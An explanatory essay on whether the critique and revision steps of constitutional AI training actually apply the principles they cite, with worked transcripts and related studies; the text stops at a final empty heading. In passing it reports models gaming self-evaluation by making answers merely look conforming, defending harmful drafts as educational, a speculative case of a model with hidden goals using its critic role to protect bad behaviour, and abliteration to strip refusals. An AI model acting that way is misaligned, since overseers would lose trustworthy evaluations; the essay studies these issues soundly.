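# Do the critique and revision steps of constitutional AI training apply the principle they cite?

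## What happens in the critique and revision stage?

Constitutional AI is a method for training language models to avoid harmful answers. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2022. Earlier methods relied on tens of thousands of human judgements about which answers were harmful. In constitutional AI, the developers write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model applies them. In the first stage, which is supervised, a model answers a request, criticises its answer under one of the principles and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become training examples. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers under a principle, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts.

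In the supervised stage, the model writes a critique of its answer before revising it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept this step in *Constitutional AI* because it may give "more transparency into the model's reasoning process". It can do so only if the critique judges the answer by the principle the model was given and the revision follows from the critique, but the procedure enforces neither condition.

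### The model that writes the drafts

The process starts from a chat model trained only to be helpful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had described the training method earlier the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In others they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful one.

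The researchers then trained a preference model on these choices. A preference model scores the answer at the end of a conversation, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. If answer A scores Δ higher than answer B, the predicted probability that a person would prefer A is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is about 73 per cent for a lead of one point and 88 per cent for a lead of two. During reinforcement learning, the chat model produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training pushes the chat model towards answers that score well. A chat model trained this way on only the helpfulness comparisons is far easier to provoke into harm than one trained on both sets. This is useful for constitutional AI because the model's drafts will usually contain something to criticise.

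To find out whether revision made answers less harmful, Bai and colleagues scored the revised answers with a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on human comparisons of harmlessness. The preference model takes as input only the conversation and the answer, not the principle or the critique, so a higher score does not by itself show that the language model applied the principle it was given. The human comparisons are also noisy. In the earlier paper, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons.

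### One round, then three more

In the 2022 paper's running example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model agrees and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which the researchers made up. The researchers then add a critique request, telling the model to identify ways in which its answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. Next, the researchers give a revision request, telling the model to rewrite the answer without any content of those seven kinds. In the rewrite, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble.

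Each of the constitution's sixteen principles for this stage pairs a critique request with a revision request. Many cover general harmfulness in slightly different words. Some are narrower, such as those about misogyny and gender bias, whether the answer suits young children, and whether it sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. Bai and colleagues describe their selection of principles as ad hoc.

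Some notation will be useful. Write x for the prompt and y₀ for the model's first draft. Round k begins with the random draw of a principle, which consists of a critique request qₖ and a revision request rₖ. The model M then writes a critique cₖ and a revision yₖ:

cₖ ~ M( · | x, yₖ₋₁, qₖ)

yₖ ~ M( · | x, yₖ₋₁, qₖ, cₖ, rₖ)

The sign ~ means "is a random sample from", and the terms after the bar are the text the model is given. The critique request qₖ appears in the second line because the researchers add each new instruction to the end of the text and delete nothing before the revision. Here yₖ is a critiqued revision. A direct revision is written without qₖ and cₖ, and for the largest models it scores almost as well on harmlessness.

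The prompt x and the revision y₁ have the same form as x and y₀, so the researchers can use the new pair as the input to another round. They repeat this until each prompt has four revisions. As described, the second round's input does not include the first critique, so the first principle can affect y₂ only through its effect on y₁. The researchers also draw each principle independently, so the same one can come up twice. If all sixteen are equally likely, about one chain in three contains a repeat.

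Even when the model finds nothing wrong in its critique, it receives the revision request and has to repeat the draft or change something anyway. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed this in a descendant of the method, described in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. Their model checks its draft against a set of principles, 8 to 15 in the first phase of training, and then outputs a decision, KEEP or REVISE. They note that the 2022 method trains on one randomly drawn principle at a time.

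The critique and revision stage can draw principles one at a time only if the constitution is a list of separable instructions. Anthropic's was such a list until January 2026, when the company replaced it with a long document that gives the reasons behind its principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, described the change as a move from rigid rules to principle-based reasoning. Anthropic uses the document to generate training conversations, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers. It did not say in its announcement whether it still uses a critique-and-revision loop. The 2022 pipeline is the one that outside researchers have copied and varied.

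### Two routes from the principle to the revision

In the wifi example, the seven adjectives influence the rewrite in two ways. They shape the critique, which then shapes the rewrite, and they also appear in the revision request, where they would be even if the critique were blank. (The earlier critique request, still in the context, contains them too.) A rewrite that satisfies the principle is therefore weak evidence that the critique affected it, because the model could have produced it from the revision request alone.

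How closely the critique request matches the revision request varies from pair to pair. In the pair about young children, both requests mention the child reader. In another pair, the critique request is about whether the human is deliberately baiting the assistant, while the revision request is only to refrain from saying anything harmful. Any thought about baiting has to come from the critique or the request that prompted it. In a third pair, the critique request lists sexism among the faults to look for, but the revision request omits it from the faults to remove. Some revision requests also add material, such as one that includes moving the conversation "in a positive direction", which is not in its critique request.

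Later versions of the pipeline separate the routes, though not to test them. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) reconstructs the pipeline with Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, and stores each principle as the same kind of pair, a critique request and a revision request. For a humorous variant modelled on xAI's Grok chatbot, the team kept a critique request about insensitivity, sexism, racism and social inappropriateness. They changed only the revision request, so that the model would call such things out sarcastically. Some of the rewrites came out in the voice of a Texas cowboy. Since nothing in the critique request called for sarcasm, it must have come through the revision request, reinforced by a sarcastic sample rewrite that the team had also put in the prompt.

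*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, removes almost all of the principle's direct influence on the revision. The model writes its critique as a structured list of required changes. The revision prompt contains that list, the user's request and the previous answer, but not the principle, and includes an instruction to use only the critique. It also includes an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which generally encourages harmlessness whatever the critique contains.

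### The worked examples in the prompt

At first, the model in the 2022 loop sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues addressed this with few-shot prompting, which places finished examples before the real task. Each example contains a conversation, both requests, a critique and a revision, all in the same format. Hugging Face also needed examples, but because its model tended to open its revisions with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which would have gone into the training data.

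A model tends to imitate the examples in its prompt. Four of the five 2022 examples concern harm, and all four use the same general critique request about harmfulness, with racism, sexism and toxicity as illustrations. The fifth concerns factual accuracy in an answer on general relativity. So when a round draws a narrower principle, such as the one about young children, most of the examples demonstrate a different and broader kind of criticism.

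In two of the harm examples, the critique finds no fault with the draft. One draft advises a user against setting fire to the boss's car, and the other answers a complaint about people on welfare. Each revision repeats its draft word for word, which at least shows the model that it may leave a good answer unchanged.

The remaining two show revisions that carry out only part of the critique. In one, a user wants to burn down a house for the insurance money. According to the critique, the answer should have pointed out the physical dangers, but the revision still mentions only that arson is a serious crime. (The critique also mistakenly states that arson "should be condoned".) The other is about sexual consent, and its revision leaves out the critique's point about minors. Neither omission looks deliberate, but a model that picks up the pattern of these examples could learn that a revision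 need not address every point.

### What goes into the training set

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a pretrained model generated another 140,335 from examples, for a total of 182,831. Each prompt goes through four rounds of critique and revision, which produces 731,324 critiques and the same number of revisions.

Bai and colleagues then paired each provocative prompt with its revised answer, leaving the draft, the principle and the critique out of the training examples. They used these examples to train a pretrained model with no chat training yet, not the model that wrote them. The critiques could therefore influence the new model only through the revisions. To keep the new model useful, they added 135,296 human-written helpfulness prompts, with two ordinary answers to each from the helpful-only model. The resulting model, SL-CAI, goes on to the reinforcement learning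 stage.

*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* is inconsistent about which revisions were used for training. It describes training on "the final revised responses" in the introduction, which would mean 182,831 rewritten answers, but on revisions "from all revisional steps" in the method section, which would mean 731,324. The second seems more likely, because the paper also describes a series of models trained on revisions up to and including the first, second, third or fourth. The choice makes some difference to how much each principle influences the data. Using all four revisions gives every principle drawn at least one answer written directly under it, whereas using only the last leaves the first three principles with whatever survived the later rewriting.

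### Relevance, accuracy, uptake and dependence

The claim that a revision "applies the principle" combines several claims, which an invented example helps to separate. Suppose the critique and revision requests drawn for this round are the pair about young children. A user wants to get rid of a roommate who plays loud music, and the draft response advises telling the landlord that the roommate deals drugs, adding that "the bastard will be gone in a week". The critique is that the draft contains a swear word, encourages the user to hit the roommate, and should suggest talking to a trusted adult. The revised response contains a warning that a false accusation could get the roommate into serious trouble and a suggestion to ask him to turn the music down.

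A critique is relevant if it discusses the quality named in its principle. This critique is relevant because it discusses swearing, violence and trusted adults, which all have to do with what suits a child.

A critique is accurate if what it says about the draft is true. This one is only partly accurate, because the draft contains the swear word it mentions but not the hitting. The critique also misses the false accusation, which is the worst thing in the draft. This omission is a serious weakness, but it doesn't make the critique less accurate, because accuracy concerns only what the critique says. A critique can also be accurate but not very relevant. For example, criticizing the same draft for encouraging slander would be accurate but might have little to do with children.

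Uptake is the share of the critique's points that the revision carries out. There was no violence to remove, so only two points count. The revision removes the swear word but doesn't add the trusted adult, so uptake is one half. *Seq@K* (2026), which evaluates how models respond to feedback over several attempts, has annotators grade whether each new attempt addresses none, some or all of the feedback. On that coarser scale, this revision would be graded "some".

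A model can receive accurate criticism and still not use it in its next answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,181 competition mathematics problems to compare a pipeline in which a dedicated reviewer sends comments to a solver with an open discussion among three peers. The reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error 86 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the peers. Yet after a useful critique, the pipeline changed its answer in only 33.6 per cent of cases, compared with 93.5 per cent for the discussion group. The two set-ups differ in more than how the criticism reaches the solver, and a changed answer does not by itself show that the criticism was used. But the gap is wide enough to rule out judging whether criticism is used by how accurate it is, at least in mathematics.

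Dependence means that a different critique would have led to a different revision. A single exchange cannot establish this. The invented revision deals with the false accusation, which the critique never mentioned, so something else prompted that change. The model might have removed the swear word without the critique too. Testing for dependence requires holding x, yₖ₋₁, qₖ and rₖ fixed, replacing cₖ with another critique and comparing the revisions. Because the model samples its words at random, two revisions under the same critique will usually differ. The test therefore needs many revisions under each critique, and it shows dependence only if the two groups differ by more than chance variation within a group would produce. A pipeline could score well on uptake and still fail this test if its critiques mostly list changes the model would have made anyway.

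## Do the critiques judge the draft by the principle they were given?

Bai and colleagues read samples of the critiques that their 52-billion-parameter model wrote. They reported that some were reasonable but that the model often made "inaccurate or overstated criticisms". They did not report how many critiques they had read, what share were wrong or what they counted as overstated. Their remark is about accuracy, and they reported nothing about whether the critiques were relevant to the principle the model was given. The only evidence on relevance in their paper is one complete transcript and the wording of the sixteen principles.

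### Four critiques of an answer about shoplifting

In the transcript, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. One helpful-only model wrote the draft, four critiques and four revisions.

The draft is practical advice on avoiding detection, and the first critique is mostly right about it. Its objection that the draft helps someone commit a crime is true, and its objection that the draft encourages theft is a fair reading. The critique also objects that the recommended goods are common targets of petty thieves, and that stealing them can hurt poorer communities and shop staff. This is unconvincing, since stealing more expensive goods would hardly be better for the staff. The first revision describes stealing as unethical and illegal, strongly advises against it, and suggests assistance programmes or food banks if the user is struggling to pay for groceries.

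In the second critique, the model correctly says that the answer identifies theft as unethical and illegal and offers alternatives, and it calls the answer perfect for those reasons. The model is still asked to revise the answer, so it swaps "against the law" for "illegal" and adds a few words about the cost of groceries.

The third critique is the most clearly inaccurate. It faults the draft for not pointing out that theft is illegal, but the draft's first sentence does so, and the model's previous critique praised the answer for it. (The previous critique is apparently no longer in the context, so the model could not have detected the contradiction.) The third critique calls for stronger discouragement, although the draft already advises "strongly" against theft. It also calls for some mention of the harm to society, which the draft does lack. Bai and colleagues sampled at temperature 1,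 which leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, so another run of this round might not have produced these complaints. The third revision adds that theft harms others and the thief, and ends with a plea not to commit a crime.

In the fourth critique, the model writes that the frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children and that the answer should have left out the legal consequences. The conversation involves no children, and the draft calls theft illegal and a crime but doesn't discuss legal consequences. In its revision, the model removes the plea it added in round three, every reference to the law, and the advice against theft that had been there since round one. This last version keeps only the statement that stealing is wrong and can hurt people, the suggestion about food banks, and a line about treating others ethically and with respect.

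The transcript does not show which principles the researchers randomly drew, so readers have to infer them from the wording of the critiques. The fourth critique is the easiest to match, because only one of the sixteen principles mentions children, and its critique request is about whether the answer includes anything inappropriate for them. If that principle was drawn, the fourth critique is the most clearly relevant to its principle, even though it is the oddest of the four. In that case, the model followed the request, and the critique is odd because the principle doesn't fit the conversation.

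The other three are much harder to match to a principle. The first would fit at least half a dozen, because so many of them cover harmful, unethical or illegal content. The third begins with a remark that the human is asking how to commit a crime, which suggests a critique request that covers the human's side of the conversation, but several do. "Perfect" could be a verdict under almost any principle. A reader can judge relevance from a critique alone only when the principle is narrow enough to be recognizable in it, and most of the sixteen are not that narrow.

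### How the researchers asked for criticism

The wording of the critique requests may explain some of the overstatement. They fall into roughly five groups:

| What the model has to supply | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest argument against the draft, or for how it could improve | 4 | The strongest argument that something in it could be read as misogynistic |
| Ways in which the draft is harmful | 3 | All the ways in which it is harmful, unethical or socially biased |
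| Ways in which the draft may be harmful or objectionable | 2 | Ways in which people might find it objectionable by commonsense moral standards |
| What the assistant should have answered instead | 1 | A better answer, after considering whether the user drew out toxic content |
| Whether the draft has a fault, or any instances of one | 6 | Whether it includes advice that may encourage illegal activity |

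In the first ten requests, the researchers ask for a case against the draft whether or not there is one to make. If all sixteen principles are equally likely to be chosen, these ten account for five-eighths of critiques, and about two-thirds of four-round chains will contain at least one request for the strongest argument.

Asking the model for the strongest argument means asking it to argue one side. Suppose the draft is the answer about food banks and the principle drawn is the one about misogyny. The model has to note whether the answer is misogynistic and then give the strongest argument it can that something in it could be interpreted that way. Even the strongest such argument is bad. A critique that makes it anyway would be relevant to the principle but overstated, because the model was asked for a strong argument rather than a true one. A critique that only reports no misogyny would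 be accurate, but the model would have ignored half of the request. Some of what Bai and colleagues saw as poor judgement may therefore have been the model following its instructions.

The problem should get worse after the first round. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision "almost always removed most aspects of harmfulness", so later rounds mostly repeated the same leading requests for answers with little left to criticise. The wording may still have had a purpose, since they hoped that critiques would help models uncover subtle harms, and asking for the strongest argument is one way to make a model look beyond its initial assessment.

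All of this is inference from the wording. In the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues did not compare leading requests with neutral ones or link the inaccurate critiques to particular principles. They did observe something similar in the reinforcement learning stage, where they thought the model's behaviour improved after they rewrote some of the principles to steer it away from preachy or over-reactive answers. None of the sixteen critique requests contains a warning against such answers.

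Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) offer more direct support in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, which adapts the critique and revision prompts for small open models. They tell the model in the critique prompt to recommend refusing "if necessary". When testing different wordings, they found these two words crucial for keeping the model from criticising harmless answers as harmful. They give no figures, but they did observe that a small change in the prompt altered how often the model made this mistake.

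Other evidence suggests that wording is only part of the explanation. Two of the worked examples in the 2022 prompt work against that wording, since their critiques find no fault even though the request presupposes harm. The model's verdict of "perfect" in the shoplifting transcript shows that it could do the same. Models also over-report faults when the question is neutral. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that applies a constitution while the model is answering, with no training. The model first scores its own answer from 1 to 5 on how well it conforms to each principle, then critiques and revises the answer only if some score falls below 3. The scoring prompt doesn't presuppose a violation, yet the model tends to report violations where an LLM judge, the larger GPT-4.1, finds none.

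The judge could be wrong in some of these disagreements. Bell and colleagues suspect that it favours answers that name each principle explicitly. It agreed with human raters about violations in 81 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the constitution, which is about as often as the raters agreed with each other. So some of the model's supposed false alarms are probably violations that a reasonable person would also have reported.

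### Critiques that follow other values

A model can also criticise a draft by a standard that nobody gave it. Bell and colleagues noticed this while preparing to compare Reflect with Self-Refine, an older method in which a model gives feedback on its own answer, revises it and repeats. They used constitutions designed to differ from the values that developers usually train into models. One includes gentle humour, postcolonial critique, the Japanese idea of *ma* (leaving space for what is unsaid) and the Lakota principle of considering seven generations ahead. When they ran Self-Refine with its original prompts, the model sometimes based its feedback on values such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which it had most likely learned in earlier training, instead of on the constitution. As a result, its answers conformed less well to the constitution.

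They then rewrote the prompts. The new feedback prompt lists every principle and requires the model to evaluate each one, organise its critique under the names of the principles, and identify concrete gaps. They also changed the worked examples to show what counts as following a principle. After these changes the method performed well.

This is a brief remark in an appendix, with no count of how often the feedback drifted. It also concerns Self-Refine, not Reflect. Self-Refine was not designed around a constitution, so Bell and colleagues had to add references to one. The original feedback prompt may have done little to direct the model to the constitution, which could explain the drift. The direction of the drift is still informative, because the model fell back on the values it already had when the instructions left room.

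The "latent value hypothesis" (Young, 2026) would help explain this. It holds that pretraining on internet text leaves human values in a model as directions in its internal representations, and that a constitution selects among these directions rather than teaching the model new values. In Young's linear model, the constitution acts as a projection, which keeps the part of a representation lying along the chosen directions and drops the rest. On this view, a principle against racism has a well-established direction to select, while one about seven generations may have only a faint one, which stronger values could crowd out. Applying the theory to critiques is an extrapolation, because it describes how models choose between answers, which is the feedback used in reinforcement learning, and not how they write critiques.

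Critiques can keep to the principles they were given, even strange ones. Bell and colleagues print three complete runs of Reflect, and in each one the critique addresses the principles that had scored badly. A small Mistral model had scored its advice on children's chores lowest on including major events in U.S. history, and its critique suggests adding the Great Depression, a line from John F. Kennedy or the Underground Railroad. Claude Haiku 3.5 marked down its tips on taking lecture notes for neglecting local resources, and its critique suggests adding campus services. GPT-4.1-mini had declined to explain how to harass people online, and its critique suggests adding a gentle joke and a statement of confidence. All three critiques are also accurate, because the drafts did lack these things, though some of the drafts had little need for them. But these three runs were picked for an appendix,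 and Reflect makes it easy for a critique to be relevant, because the prompt lists the principles that scored badly and the model only has to elaborate on them.

The 2022 procedure falls somewhere between the two. The critique request states the principle, which should limit drift, but the worked examples may pull the model towards the same general criticism about harm every time. This would be hard to notice, because a general complaint about harm is relevant to most of the sixteen principles. It would show up only under the narrow ones, for instance as a critique about racism when the principle was about sounding like a sensitive friend. Bai and colleagues did not report a breakdown of critiques by principle that would reveal it.

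### Faults that the critique misses

The errors so far are mostly faults that the model invented or exaggerated. Chacón Menke and Tan studied the opposite error, in which the model overlooks a serious fault. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ordinary chat models have already had safety training, so the researchers suppressed each model's tendency to refuse harmful requests in order to separate the effects of that training from those of self-critique. They used abliteration, which removes a single direction from the model's internal activations.

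Each model answered the same 90 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with 15 from each of six categories such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. The model was then asked to critique its answer for harmful, unethical, dangerous and illegal content, using the same critique request each time, and to rewrite the answer based on the critique. HarmBench's classifier labelled the drafts and revisions as harmful or not. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

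| Model | Harmful drafts | Harmful revisions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.7% | 8.9% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 18.9% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.9% | 26.7% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.1% | 56.7% | 30% |

With 90 prompts per model, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points. The gap between Llama and Gemma after revision could be chance, but Qwen is clearly worse than the rest. Chacón Menke and Tan traced this to the critique step, where Qwen often failed to identify harmful content. Across the four models, they found that revisions stayed harmful mainly because the model had not detected the harm in its critique, or had tried to deal with it by adding a warning and leaving the content in place. On cybercrime prompts, the models often used the critique to defend their drafts as educational.

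The table measures harm in the answers, not the quality of the critiques. Chacón Menke and Tan do not say how many critiques missed the harm, so their explanation for Qwen's result rests on their reading of its output. The revision prompt also tells the model to refuse politely if the question itself is harmful. Each model therefore had a second chance to catch what its critique had missed, yet Qwen still left 51 of its 90 answers harmful. Critiques that approved the draft may have made Qwen less likely to refuse, or Qwen may have failed to recognise the harm at either step, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

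It is also unclear why some models were better critics. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. When it refused, its reasoning often included questions about the user's intent and the possible risks, which were typically missing when it complied. But the version tested is built on Llama, and the plain Llama model did nearly as well in relative terms. In the abstract of the workshop version, Chacón Menke and Tan contrast the Llama-based models with the others, which they say struggled to detect harm after abliteration. This procedure, which removed the refusals, could also have damaged some models' ability to recognise harm. That possibility is worth taking seriously because small size alone does not explain Qwen's failures. Earlier work had reported that models with fewer than 22 billion parameters could not correct their own unethical output, but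 Liu, Xue and colleagues found in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* that much smaller ones can if they have had suitable safety training.

A missed fault need not mean that the model has no inkling of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, investigated this at OpenAI, in work that Bai and colleagues describe as very similar to their own supervised stage. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries in the way human labellers did. In one example, the story is set in the video game Minecraft, the summary places it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the game. The same model also learned to answer a simpler question, whether a given summary has any flaw at all. The researchers turned its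 answer into a score:

score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

Here Pr[Yes] is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes". A single model learned both tasks, so any information it uses to compute this score should also be available when it writes a critique. Saunders and colleagues could therefore compare how well a model detects flawed answers with how well it explains the flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear trend of critiques catching up with detection. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". Even so, human labellers who had the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than labellers who worked alone.

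Saunders and colleagues also had a way to handle good answers, which the 2022 constitutional pipeline lacks. Their critique task, like many of the constitutional requests, requires the model to find a flaw even in a perfect summary. But they could use the score above to decide whether to ask for a critique, and a second score, for helpfulness, to discard bad critiques.

The results of Bai and colleagues show a similar mismatch between recognising and explaining. Models could score well over 90 per cent when asked which answer in each of 221 pairs was more helpful, honest and harmless, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder pairs. Yet their largest model's critiques were often wrong. This comparison is only suggestive, because picking the better of two answers is easier than saying what is wrong with one. But the model may have recognised the harm and been unable to describe it, which would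 explain how a poor critique could precede a good revision.

Models have done better as critics in more recent work, at least in some settings. Bell and colleagues argue that instruction-tuned models are better at identifying violations in their own answers than at avoiding them. In the mathematics experiments by Yang and colleagues, the dedicated reviewer was right far more often than not. Neither group compared how well models detect flaws with how well they explain them, so their results do not show whether the gap that Saunders and colleagues found has closed.

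### Whether the errors build up

The LessWrong post *model driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* argues that constitutional AI and other methods that train models on their own outputs might make a model's faults worse if its critiques are unreliable. A model with a blind spot could approve answers that share it, and the next model would learn from those answers. Researchers have long known of this risk in weak supervision, the older practice of training on cheap or machine-made labels. More speculatively, a model with hidden long-term goals could use its position as critic to protect bad behaviour or pass its goals on. The post recommends keeping humans central to the feedback process, or at least giving them the final judgement, as Saunders and colleagues did. It also acknowledges that experiments so far had found more benefit than harm.

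One commenter quoted the passage about inaccurate critiques and remarked that Anthropic had apparently noticed the problem "but didn't worry much". In the paper's next sentence, Bai and colleagues explain why: the revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers. The preference model's harmlessness scores supported this, rising with every round of revision, though Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end.

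This is good evidence that bad critiques do not make answers more harmful on average, but weaker evidence about other kinds of damage. A critique about children, who were not involved, led the revision to remove the shoplifting answer's statement that theft is illegal. A harmlessness score could easily miss that loss. Helpfulness scores did fall as revisions accumulated. Excessive criticism may have contributed, but declining to help with a crime also makes an answer look less helpful, and the scores do not separate the two causes.

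The 2022 pipeline also limits how far errors can compound, because the model trained on the revisions does not criticise another generation of drafts in the supervised stage. Errors can build up only within a chain of four rounds. In the shoplifting transcript they mostly went in different directions, as the model emphasised the law in round three and deleted the reference to it in round four.

Bell and colleagues came closer to testing a second generation. They trained models on revisions produced by Reflect, then ran those models through Reflect again. The results were sometimes worse than with a model that had no such training. They suggest that the trained models had learned to make answers look as if they conformed, for instance by naming the principles, so the self-evaluation step passed answers that broke the principles in substance. They did not test this explanation, and they also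 suggest that nearly conforming answers are harder to criticise.

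## Do the revisions carry out what the critiques ask for?

Bai and colleagues did not report how many of the changes suggested in the critiques appeared in the revisions. They scored the revisions for harmlessness, but a revision can be more harmless than the original response without including any of those changes. Most of the evidence on whether revisions follow critiques comes from other tasks, such as summarising posts, revising reports and solving mathematics problems. In many of those experiments, the feedback came from people or from a model with access to the right answer.

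### Counting the points

To measure uptake, a grader splits the critique into separate points, discards the false ones, and calculates the share of the remaining points that the revision carries out.

Suppose a user asks for a diet to follow before a wedding. The draft recommends 600 calories a day, tells the user to stop taking prescribed tablets because they cause bloating, and calls overweight people lazy. The model's critique is that the draft insults overweight people, doesn't suggest seeing a doctor, doesn't mention exercise, and recommends laxatives. The draft doesn't recommend laxatives, which leaves three objections for the revision to address.

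Here are three possible revisions. Revision A drops the insult and suggests seeing a doctor, but keeps the diet and the advice about the tablets. Revision B raises the diet to 1,600 calories and tells the user to keep taking the tablets, but changes nothing else. Revision C is a refusal to give a diet, with a suggestion to ask a doctor. The harmlessness scores below are invented, and the draft's score is −2.0.

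| | Revision A | Revision B | Revision C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the insult | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests seeing a doctor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions exercise | No | No | No |
| Uptake | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Harmlessness score | −1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Revision B makes none of the changes the critique asks for, but it is still a large improvement because it corrects the two most dangerous pieces of advice, which the critique did not mention. It scores 1.7 points higher than Revision A, so the predicted probability that a person would prefer it to A is about 85 per cent. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the critique had worked better in B than in A.

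Revision C is a refusal, so it removes everything in the draft and satisfies every request to remove something, whether or not the model used the critique. If the grader kept the false point about laxatives, every revision would also get credit for a change it never had to make, since none of them recommends laxatives. B's uptake would then rise from zero to a quarter.

One way to correct for such unearned credit is to have the model also revise the same drafts without seeing the critiques, then grade these direct revisions against the critiques. If revisions written with the critiques carry out 60 per cent of the points and direct revisions carry out 40 per cent, the critiques added only about 20 percentage points.

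By a rough count, the revisions in the 2022 paper's shoplifting transcript carry out everything the critiques request, apart from one false point. The first revision drops all the advice on stealing, which deals with every objection at once, as Revision C does. The second critique contains no complaint, so there is nothing to count. The third contains the false point and two other requests, and the revision carries out both requests. The fourth revision also makes the changes requested in its critique.

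Uptake is therefore complete in all three rounds where there is something to count. The fourth revision is still arguably worse than the third, because the model followed a misguided critique and also deleted advice that the critique had not complained about. High uptake doesn't show whether the critique was sound or what else the revision changed.

### Revising under human feedback

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the loop, in which people wrote the critiques. A model summarises a Reddit post, a person writes feedback on the summary, and the model writes several revisions. The researchers then train a model on the revision that seems to fit the feedback best.

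The first experiment tested whether models could carry out an explicit request. Each test sentence contained up to ten offensive words, and the model had to remove one to three named words and change nothing else. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time. The next largest, with about 6.7 billion, did so 8.7 per cent of the time, and the two smallest about 1 per cent. Instruction training did not help, as the largest InstructGPT model scored 35.6 per cent.

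Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could use feedback, but even these failed more than half the time. The test was strict, since any stray change to the sentence counted as a failure. Bai and colleagues' model had 52 billion parameters, between the two largest GPT-3 models. It had also been trained for chat and was given worked examples to imitate, so its score on this test could have been quite different.

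The summaries were a more realistic task. Two of the researchers wrote feedback on summaries of 100 posts, often making several points about a summary. In one post, a woman suspects that her boyfriend lied about visiting an old flame. The feedback was to drop the word "committed" and to mention that the visit was early in the relationship, that he denied it when they were both drunk, that he has lied before, and that she is unsure about raising it again. The selected revision makes the first four changes and hints at the fifth. A revision made without feedback keeps "committed" and adds only that she is torn.

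Scheurer and colleagues graded the revisions on whether they carried out at least one point, more than one, or all of them. With feedback, and with the best of 20 revisions selected, 72 per cent carried out at least one point. Without feedback, only 15 per cent did.

That gap probably overstates what the feedback contributed. The selection step used a text-embedding model to pick the revision closest in meaning to the feedback, which favours revisions that repeat the feedback. Without feedback, the model often returned the summary unchanged, so the 15 per cent partly reflects a failure to revise at all. Requiring only one point is also a weak test when the feedback makes four or five.

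In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) describe Bai and colleagues' supervised stage as an application of their own method in which a model writes the feedback. They repeated the comparison with crowdworkers and 500 posts. This time each piece of feedback addressed only the most important fault in the summary. Other crowdworkers judged whether the revisions had fixed that fault and how the revisions compared with the original summaries.

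| Revision | Fixes the main fault | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| With feedback | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| With feedback, best of five | 57.4% | 69.1% |

The middle row is the closest to constitutional AI, where the model writes one revision and nobody selects among several. Feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the main fault by 19 percentage points, but it raised the share that people preferred by only 4.5 points, an increase that could be due to chance. Most of the gain in quality came from asking the model to try again. The model also fixed the main fault in almost a third of cases without being told what it was, so up to three-fifths of the fixes in the middle row might have happened without the feedback.

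The crowdworkers also wrote their own summaries from scratch, and these avoided the main fault only 74 per cent of the time, even though the same worker had identified it. Some of the feedback may have been hard to satisfy in a summary of at most 48 tokens, about two sentences.

These results apply only loosely to harmlessness. Fixing a harmful draft usually means deleting something, which is easier than fixing a typical summary, where the model has to find a missing detail in the post and fit it in. On the other hand, people wrote the feedback on the summaries, and it was probably more accurate than the critiques in the 2022 constitutional AI experiments.

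Feedback also seems less useful in the 2022 summaries when the draft is already good. When the original ranked fourth out of five competing summaries, revisions with feedback beat it 83 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent for revisions without. When it ranked second, revisions with feedback beat it 8 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for those without. This reversal is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a summary in second place can lose to only one rival, and because the researchers counted a tie as half a win, which favours revisions that merely copy the original. If the pattern holds, it would matter for the later rounds of constitutional revision, where the draft is usually harmless already.

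### Finding the fault and fixing it

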